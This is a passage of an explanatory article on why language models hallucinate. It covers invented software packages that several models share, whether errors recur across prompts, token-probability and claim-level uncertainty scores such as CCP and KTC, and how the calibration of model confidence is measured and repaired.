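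One-off facts can also be useful. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the monofact rate in training sets on materials science and gene regulation. They then counted discoveries, meaning correct answers from test sets that postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs and so could not have been memorised. More monofacts led to more discoveries in both model families, and the diversity of the training data did not explain the effect.

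This does not contradict the theorem of Kalai and Vempala, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Chemistry has regularities that make some unseen formulas much more likely to be true than others. If the new candidates that a model writes are true with average probability $\gamma$, it produces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every false candidate. That is one discovery per false candidate at $\gamma = 0.5$ and one per nine at $\gamma = 0.1$. For birthdays, $\gamma$ is 1/365. A high monofact rate seems to make a model write more statements that are not in its training text, and the subject matter determines how often those statements are false.

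The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked their answers for nonexistent software packages. (A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry.) Churilov took the prompts from an earlier experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, who had separated topics that were recent in 2023 from older ones.

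All five models invented more packages for the recent topics. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 3.10% of the packages they mentioned for recent topics did not exist, compared with 2.28% for older topics. On questions written by a language model, the figures were 5.44% and 4.79%. Models released in late 2025 or 2026 have presumably seen text about packages from 2023, so a training cutoff probably doesn't explain the gap. Newer packages have had less time to be mentioned, which fits the idea that frequency matters. But newer topics may also be harder, and nobody can count the mentions without the training data.

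Another comparison in the same data shows that such inferences are fragile. In the earlier experiment, models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python. In Churilov's, every model invented them more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The reversal may come from the change in models or the change in method. The earlier team mostly asked each model to list the packages its code needed, while Churilov took the names from import statements and install commands.

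### Which wrong answers it gives

A bigram model's errors are easy to trace because it can write only pairs of items that appear in its training data. Each false film fact is therefore a chain of pairs that all occur in true facts. If the data contain a drama from 1994 and another from 2011, the model may give either film the other's year, because it picks from the years of all the dramas in the data, in proportion to how often each year occurs.

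Large language models take far more context into account, and nobody can trace their errors in this way from the outside. Associations between words may still contribute to these errors. Kim and colleagues compare some of them to a well-known puzzle. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues suggest that the words around a question can similarly make a wrong answer fit, but they did not test this analogy by changing how often the words occur together in training.

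Another way to look for a pattern is to check whether separate models invent the same thing. Churilov's five models, from four companies, produced 2,282 different package names that did not exist at the time. All five models invented 104 of these names, and another 128 came from exactly four models. On average across pairs of models, both had invented 22% of the names that either had. A model can write any name, so models guessing independently would almost never agree on one.

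Models also agree when they are right, so agreement of this kind needs careful checking. An earlier version of Churilov's study reported 127 shared names, but 26 of them came from correct code, in which the name used to import a module differs from the name of the package that contains it. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries by two methods and in two rounds, and compared each package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name.

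Churilov proposes that the models produced the remaining 104 names because they learned from the same tutorials, which call packages by informal names, or because they extend naming conventions too far. The second explanation has some support, since 54 of the names are one character away from a registered package, but the Python registry alone holds about 857,000 names, so a short invented name will often be close to a real one by chance. The study tested neither explanation. The prompts may also have suggested the names, since all five models received the same prompts.

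In the earlier experiment, 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so the models were partly mixing up the two languages. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that no longer existed, so outdated training text was a minor cause. But 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models tested. The models of 2023 and 2024 therefore usually invented different names, and this is still true in Churilov's data.

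*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger agreement, but on an easier task. Thirteen models wrote 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects, marking one of four options as correct. Other models then answered the questions with the options shuffled. They chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about its invented concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph.

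Zhou and colleagues looked for simple strategies that could explain this. In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not reach 86%. Always choosing the option with the lowest perplexity would have picked the marked option in about a third of the direct questions and about half of the paragraph-based ones. People who tried to guess the answers did worse than every model. The older GPT-NeoX 20B could not do the task, but the base version of the more recent Mistral 7B could, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation.

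A model can pick out which of four options another model marked as correct by responding to the same cues of style and plausibility. It does not have to come up with the option itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked three systems about the initials PGGB, each gave a different expansion. The multiple-choice experiment therefore supports the view that models have learned similar patterns for what an answer looks like, but it cannot show that they would invent the same birthday. It is still a reason for caution when using one model to check another, because the second may select a falsehood for the same reasons that the first wrote it.

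### Whether the same error comes back

The earlier package experiment also measured how often a single model repeats an invented name. The team took 500 prompts that had led one of four models to invent a package, and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. In the rest, it came back in only some of the runs.

The team chose prompts that had already produced an invented name, which favours names that the model repeats. Suppose that a model always invents the same name on 10 prompts, and that on 100 others it invents a name one time in ten. A single pass over all 110 prompts will catch about ten names of each kind, so about half of the prompts caught will have a fixed error, compared with one in eleven of all the prompts. The 43% is therefore a fair guide to how often an invented name that a user has already met will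 return, but it overstates the share of prompts with a fixed error. The figure also comes from models of 2023 and 2024. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so those results can't show how often a current model repeats an invented name.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tests for recurrence by varying the prompt rather than repeating it exactly. It covers 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3 from 2024, and takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer to each question. This involves no random draw, so any change in the answer comes from the prompt. The paper reports "ambiguity", the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.

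On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity ranged from 31% to 61% among the largest models of each family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, it ranged from 17% to 23%. These figures include questions that the model got right under some or all of the prompts, so they are not shares of errors. Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompts by shuffling the answer options for Med-HALT and the worked examples before the question for TruthfulQA, so the figures don't show what happens when a user rewords a question. They paraphrased the questions in a third set, Wiki-FACTOR, but did not explicitly check that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

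Ambiguity is also a very strict measure, because a question counts as ambiguous even if nine out of ten prompts lead to the same answer. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculate self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They call a question persistent if this probability is at least 0.8, which the nine-to-one case just reaches. By this measure, most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while a much larger share of those on Med-HALT changed with the prompt.

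The contrast fits what we would expect from the training text. A popular misconception appears there many times, so the model should give it a high probability under any prompt. A rare medical detail may leave several options about equally probable, and a trivial change can then alter the answer. This explanation is still an interpretation, because nobody counted the misconceptions in the training data, and the two sets differ in what was shuffled as well as in subject. TruthfulQA also uses questions chosen because popular belief about them is wrong, so the test shows that stable, copied falsehoods exist but not how common they are among all errors.

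The type of question does not determine ambiguity by itself, either. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, but the first had an ambiguity of 61% and the second 31%, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

Multiple-choice tests don't closely resemble how people use chatbots. In the more recent study, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer open-ended factual questions, and varied the wording, the instruction and the decoding settings. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. They never answered another 36% correctly, and never expressed uncertainty about them. They also never answered the remaining 2% correctly, but expressed uncertainty at least once.

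A single correct answer is enough to put a question in the 62% group, so some questions may be there because the model guessed correctly. A model that guesses independently among ten equally plausible answers will be right at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. The 62% therefore doesn't establish that the models knew the answers and that most errors came from phrasing. Kim and colleagues report that the typical question in this group was answered correctly under only 17% of rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. These low rates are compatible with guessing among a handful of candidates, or with having learned a fact but rarely producing it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

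The 36% covers errors where the model was always wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. It is also an upper limit, because testing another rewording could remove questions from this group but not add any. Much of the apparent firmness also disappears when the model is allowed to say "I don't know". When Kim and colleagues added an instruction permitting this, the share of errors that were always wrong and always confident fell from 36% to 4%.

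### How far the errors are random

Which questions a model gets wrong is the least random part of hallucination. The invented biographies are good evidence that a model makes fewer false statements about facts it sees more often, because the facts shown more often were chosen at random. Current commercial models probably follow a similar pattern, but the public evidence cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effects of difficulty, novelty and other properties of a fact. It is reasonable for a builder to expect more errors on obscure subjects, but not to infer an error rate from a monofact rate.

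The wrong answers follow the training text in form and, fairly often, in content. Popular misconceptions and invented package names that five models share are too regular to be chance guesses. However, most invented package names came from only one or a few models, and no study here could have predicted a particular false answer in advance.

Some wrong answers recur every time a question is asked, while others never do. The proportions depend on the model, the kind of question and what the experimenter changes, so they have to be measured for each system on its own questions. The test should run each prompt several times at the temperature that users will get, then reword it. It should record the wrong answers themselves, because an error rate doesn't show whether the model repeated one false answer or guessed differently each time.

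## Judging a statement by its fluency or token probability

Most readers see only one answer and never rerun the prompt to check whether it changes. They can still consider whether that answer sounds right, and a developer with access to the model's probabilities can look up how probable each token was.

### Why a false sentence reads as well as a true one

Fluency doesn't reveal whether a model's statement is true, because the model generates true and false statements from the same probabilities. An invented birthday appears where a date belongs, surrounded by the words a true biography would contain. A clumsily worded falsehood would have a low probability, so the model would seldom produce it. Kim and colleagues decline to define a plausible error as a fluent one because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so fluency doesn't distinguish between outputs.

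Perplexity puts a number on the same impression and shares its weakness. Take a false sentence of 12 tokens, eleven of them ordinary words with a probability of 0.95 each and one an invented date with a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{11\ln 0.95+\ln 0.01}{12}\right)\approx 1.54.$$

A true sentence in unusual wording, with a probability of 0.6 for every token, has a perplexity of $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. A filter that selects for low perplexity would keep the false sentence and reject the true one. Only one of the false sentence's twelve tokens carries the factual claim, and averaging over all twelve masks that token's low probability. A 30-token sentence with the same invented date would have a perplexity of only 1.23, even though there would be no more evidence for the date.

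Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them doesn't help here, since the false sentence still scores higher, at 0.0057 against 0.0022 for the true one. Using only the least probable token ranks this pair correctly, with 0.01 for the false sentence and 0.6 for the true one. But a token can also have a low probability for harmless reasons. If a true sentence opened with "Remarkably", and that word had a probability of 0.01, the sentence would score as badly as the false one. A useful score has to separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about how to word it.

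### One fact, many wordings

A fact's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to state it, so checking only one wording can mislead. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the correct country, got a lower probability than "Canada".

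Suppose a model gives a true answer a total probability of 60%, divided equally among six wordings, and a false answer 25% in a single wording. The true answer is more than twice as probable as the false one, but the most probable wording is false. Each true wording has a probability of only 10%, so it also looks like a guess to anyone who checks its probability.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing out the rarity of the wording. Their score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

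$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})},$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". In one of their examples the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". With invented numbers, "Whirlpool bath" might have a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in, a ratio of 200. "Puddle" might have 0.001 and 0.0001, a ratio of only 10. The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. On another science set, ARC Easy, accuracy fell from 74% to 63%, so rarity was not always what held the right answer back.

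In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how often competing wordings could change a model's choice. Other wordings can have taken at most the probability that remains after adding up the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it cannot have changed the choice. With two options at 0.55 and 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the choice would be the same. When the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models. With such prompts, the correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options.

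Showing the model the options is a simple remedy for multiple-choice tests. Open questions have no such list, so the probability may still be divided among many wordings of the same answer, and a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the model is uncertain. One alternative is to sample several answers and group them by meaning. Another is to use a single answer and correct its probabilities word by word.

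### Scoring the words that carry the fact

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several next words. The words may introduce different topics, such as a year of graduation or a field of study. They may be different ways of saying the same thing. Or they may give conflicting values for one fact, such as different years. Only this last kind of uncertainty bears on whether the statement is true.

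Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), takes the ten most probable words at each position and puts each one in place of the word the model wrote. A second, much smaller model then compares the altered text with the original. This model performs natural language inference: it labels one text as entailing another, contradicting it, or doing neither. Words that entail the original count as the same claim, words that contradict it count as rival values, and the method ignores the rest:

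$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{\text{entail}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{\text{entail or contradict}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}.$$

A model writing "Her father was a doctor" might give "doctor" a probability of 0.30 as the last word, "physician" 0.20, "lawyer" 0.10 and "wealthy" 0.25. The 0.30 alone makes the claim look doubtful. CCP adds the probability of "physician", which means the same thing, and leaves out "wealthy", which starts a different claim. If the inference model labels "lawyer" a contradiction, CCP is $(0.30 + 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10)$, or 0.83. With an invented birthday, every alternative date contradicts the one written, so ten equally probable dates give a CCP of 0.1. CCP would still be 0.1 if all 365 dates were equally probable, because the calculation includes only ten candidates. Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the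 product of the CCP values for its words.

The two earlier sentences are now ranked correctly. The invented date still scores low. The true sentence, in which each token had probability 0.6, scores close to 1 if the remaining 0.4 went to synonyms and other ways of continuing.

In a generated biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, where plain probability had flagged a correct claim. For a proper test, Fadeeva and colleagues had language models write biographies of 100 famous people and used GPT-4 to split the text into single claims. An automatic checker with access to Wikipedia, FactScore, then labelled the English claims. The AUROC figures for four models were:

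| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity of the claim | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. CCP leads in every column, but a score of 0.66 means it still rates a true claim as more suspect than a false one about a third of the time. Perplexity performs close to chance, even when computed on one claim at a time. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo are low partly because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token.

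Errors in the labels probably pull all these numbers towards 0.5, since FactScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of claims. On 100 Vicuna claims labelled by people, CCP reached 0.78 and FactScore itself 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a checker that consults Wikipedia, but the sample is small for that conclusion. Between 6% and 29% of claims in their data were false, so 100 claims probably include at most thirty false ones, and chance could account for a gap of 0.06. The subjects were also the most famous people since 1900, according to GPT-4, so the test is weak evidence of how the scores perform on people whom the training text mentions once.

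A larger comparison, *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, August 2026), scored 9,359 claims from human-annotated answers by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP again had the best overall AUROC, ahead of plain token probabilities, token entropy and SAR, an earlier method that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning.

Dentan and colleagues also offer a cheaper method, KTC, which does without the inference model. It treats two candidate tokens as contradictory if they tend to have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, because such tokens can stand in for each other. After "$1,", for example, "699" and "499" are rivals. After "$1,699 with", the candidates "an" and "the" are only different ways to go on. KTC puts the candidates' probabilities in a diagonal matrix $\Pi$ and links the compatible candidates in a graph with Laplacian $L$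 (a matrix that records which candidates are linked, and how strongly). The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues of

$$\Pi^{1/2}\,e^{-\tau L}\,\Pi^{1/2},$$

after rescaling so that they add up to one; $\tau$ is a positive setting. If all the candidates contradict one another, $L$ is zero and the score is simply the token entropy. The more compatible they are, the further it falls towards zero.

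KTC's advantage over CCP is in the claims it ranks as most suspicious. Over the part of the ranking that contains the first fifth of all false claims, an average of 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP. This may suit a developer who wants few false alarms, but four fifths of the false claims go unflagged at that setting. Dentan and colleagues chose KTC's settings using the same annotated answers they tested it on, though its advantage in accuracy relative to computation also held on a larger set without human annotations.

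The contradiction test adds little to KTC's performance, most of which comes from the token probabilities. Without the test, KTC reduces to token entropy, and the area under its precision–recall curve (a summary of what share of flagged claims are false as the detector flags more of them) falls only from 0.476 to 0.452.

The two papers report very different running times for CCP. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller inference model, without counting the time to split the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues reported that it took 46% of generation time on a graphics processor and up to 369% without one, compared with 5.6% for KTC. Hardware and batching probably explain much of the difference, so a builder would need to measure the added time on the system that will run the check.

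### When a wrong answer has a high probability

Token probability is most informative when the answer is a single token from a short list, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The letter represents the whole answer and has no synonyms that would split the probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that, when questions were suitably formatted, the probabilities large models gave to lettered options matched how often those options were right.

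In longer text, a token's position also matters, because each probability depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. Once a model has written an invented date in a biography, it will usually give that date a high probability when it repeats it, so the first mention is the one to score. The same problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the doubtful choice may be in the reasoning, and the final answer may only copy it.

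Even a score taken from the right token at its first mention can miss an error. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty although it can answer the question correctly. They tested seven open models from 2024, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. They kept trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, in one greedy run and five sampled ones.
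2. They asked these questions again after an irrelevant introduction. In one version a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers test questions and only needs to pass.
3. They took the wrong answers and counted those whose certainty lay above a cut-off, which they had set so as to misclassify as few right and wrong answers as possible.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the cut-off, whether the measure was the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. Instruction-tuned models did worse. After the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The 27-billion-parameter model did no better than the 9-billion-parameter model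 in the same family.

The story about Bob is an odd test of certainty because it describes a student who can make mistakes without serious consequences. A model might give a wrong answer a high probability because that answer suits the story. But models also made confident errors after the child's introduction, which contains no such hint.

Any cut-off will leave some errors on the wrong side by chance, but the two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on one trivia set, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, while random selections from the model's errors overlapped by less than 4%. Something about those questions, or about the model's representation of them, makes the confident error recur.

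The 10–40% applies only to errors on questions that a model can answer in a plainer setting. It excludes popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat with high probability under every prompt, so the share among all errors could be higher or lower. The experiment does show that raising the cut-off to lower the error rate would also discard many correct answers, because they had low certainty too.

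When the prompt allowed "I don't know", there were few errors on which the model remained confident under every rewording, but those few are hard to detect. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty, including signals from repeated answers and internal activations. On average, the detectors missed 50% of these errors, compared with 31% of the errors for which the model expressed doubt in some version of the prompt. Results varied widely between detectors.

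### How readers judge fluent answers

Readers have even less to go on, since chatbots don't normally display token probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge an answer from its wording alone. They showed questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, to 301 native English speakers in the United States, who estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

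In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They overestimated how often the models were right, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimate, but it cannot explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who were used to better answers would have guessed too high even if they read carefully.

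The second experiment, with 179 people, presented each explanation in three lengths, with opening language that expressed low, medium or high confidence. People had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The opening language also affected their trust. When it matched the model's own probability, their estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

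A hedge therefore helps a reader only if it varies with the chance of error. An assistant that hedges every answer may lower readers' trust in all of them, but readers still can't tell which ones to check. Hedges that do vary must be based on a score, and they will mislead readers wherever the score is wrong. If a developer based them on perplexity, the sentence with the invented date would sound more confident than the true one in unusual wording. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found would still be worded confidently, whichever of their three measures the developer used.

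## Checking whether a model's confidence is calibrated

A builder should test whether a confidence score is calibrated before using it to decide when an assistant hedges. The test requires only a set of questions with known answers.

### From a batch of answers to one number

To check calibration, evaluators ask the model a set of questions and record its confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1. They mark the answers right or wrong, group them by similar confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on American medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its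 answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, which is just below the diagonal. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single figure. With $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 35 right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

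The choice of bins can hide errors. If 40 of the 50 answers at 0.6 had been right, both bins would be off by 0.20, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.20. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero. Ten bins are common. Some researchers cut the scale at fixed points, while others put the same number of predictions in each bin, as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* does. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 50 answers at each of these two confidences would still have an ECE of about 0.045 on average, by chance, so small differences on small tests mean little.

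### Why a calibrated model can still invent birthdays

A user needs to know the probability that a given answer is true. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which implies that a calibrated base model must hallucinate, uses a different sense of calibration. It concerns whether the claims a model writes with a given probability are equally common in real text, so it doesn't show that calibration in the user's sense is a fault.

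When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a base model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is a correct estimate. The system misleads readers when it prints one date without that probability. If it printed "3 July, confidence 0.3%", the date would still almost certainly be wrong, but readers would know how unlikely it was.

A model can be calibrated as measured by $\delta$, the gap in the error bound, but not in the confidence it states, or the reverse. In the earlier example of 100 people, the model that gives the 80 known birthdays and abstains on the rest counts as miscalibrated as measured by $\delta$. But if it states full confidence in each of the 80, its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A base model with a $\delta$ of zero might invent a date and, when asked how sure it is, write "95%", because people who state a birthday are usually sure of it. So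 the theorem is no reason for developers to avoid calibrated confidence in an assistant.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which works best for multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* replaced one option with "none of the above" and found that accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, seemed biased against choosing that option. Reasoning before answering inflates the probability, because the final answer often only copies a choice already made in the reasoning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens in a reasoning model and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

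Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true". The Anthropic team called this probability P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, though the examples did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for code or long maths solutions.

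The same team trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 correct answers got a target of two thirds. The classifier was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where it was mostly underconfident. On arithmetic, it still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, although its probabilities were inaccurate. On a passage-completion task, its scores were uniformly low.

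Any chatbot can state its confidence in words or numbers, but that statement is generated text and depends on the prompt, like the rest of its output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. On another question, it first said it didn't know and then invented a detailed answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) as finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A calibration result therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test, so the test should use the same prompt as the product.

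Stated confidence may also be least useful for catching the errors a model makes confidently, which are the ones readers most need help to spot. Kim and colleagues found that verbal signals are suited to detecting errors when the model expresses doubt, while internal activations are more informative when it stays confident whatever the wording.

### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The plots cover only the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the multiple-choice answers A to D, so they do not show how well calibrated it was on open questions or when it stated its confidence in words.

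Open questions need a measure that treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Their confidence is the share of the largest group, which estimates

$$\max_k \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}\hat p(z\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible response and $B(z)$ its meaning. They then checked how often the largest group was right.

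More than 650 evaluations covered trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. Calibration did not depend on accuracy. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers also vary more, so its measured confidence is lower. Instruction-tuned versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

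The proposed explanation extends the argument about why pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Suppose that whenever the largest group holds 70% of a model's answers, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every response in the largest group on those questions would then reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. The conjecture, which has partial proofs, is that pretraining finds these adjustments. For this to happen, the model must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings.

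A question about the capital of France should meet that condition, unlike a maths problem that takes several steps. In the experiments, as predicted, base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once but miscalibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. Surprisingly, they were underconfident when they reasoned. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

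The theory also predicts that training on preferences or rewards is riskier for calibration than fine-tuning on example dialogues, because only the latter uses cross-entropy, as pretraining does. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than the version that had also undergone direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits the prediction, but the comparison covers only three models.

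The confidence a base model states can still be unreliable. Damani and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to write a confidence next to each answer and found an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models in the same series on different questions and found their sampled answers well calibrated. The variation among a model's answers seems to contain information about its accuracy that is largely missing from the confidence it writes.

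*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model's calibration could be used to score an assistant's answers, using five Qwen3 models and their base versions. The base models' confidences performed poorly compared with checking how often the assistant's repeated answers agreed. One plausible reason is that a base model is calibrated over the answers it would write itself, and the assistant's answers come from a different distribution.

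### Measurements on current models

Outsiders generally cannot query the base versions of commercial models, so recent tests compare finished products and cannot be used to work out how much of any miscalibration comes from post-training. Calibration differs widely between products. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence across 123 answers from clean material, but only 82.9% of them were right. Burying the evidence hardly changed either figure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

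*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for Gemini 3, even though Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model in the test. At the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 and Gemini 3.1 by 0.12. A builder who plans to act only on the most confident answers should check the error at that level first, because two models with the same ECE can differ greatly there.

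*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models of the previous generation. Larger models did better within every family, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so they may have scored better partly because they were right more often.

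Some miscalibrated models are underconfident. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* classes as unknowable, the stronger models tended to state a confidence of 25%, which stands for "I don't know", but they guessed right far more often than that.

### Repairing the numbers

The easiest way to correct miscalibration is to rescale the model's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting in sampling, but the developer chooses $T$ to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. In the 2022 Anthropic experiments, a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. If such a model gave one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 would lower the 0.97 to about 0.68. Scaling doesn't change which option is most probable,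 so accuracy stays the same.

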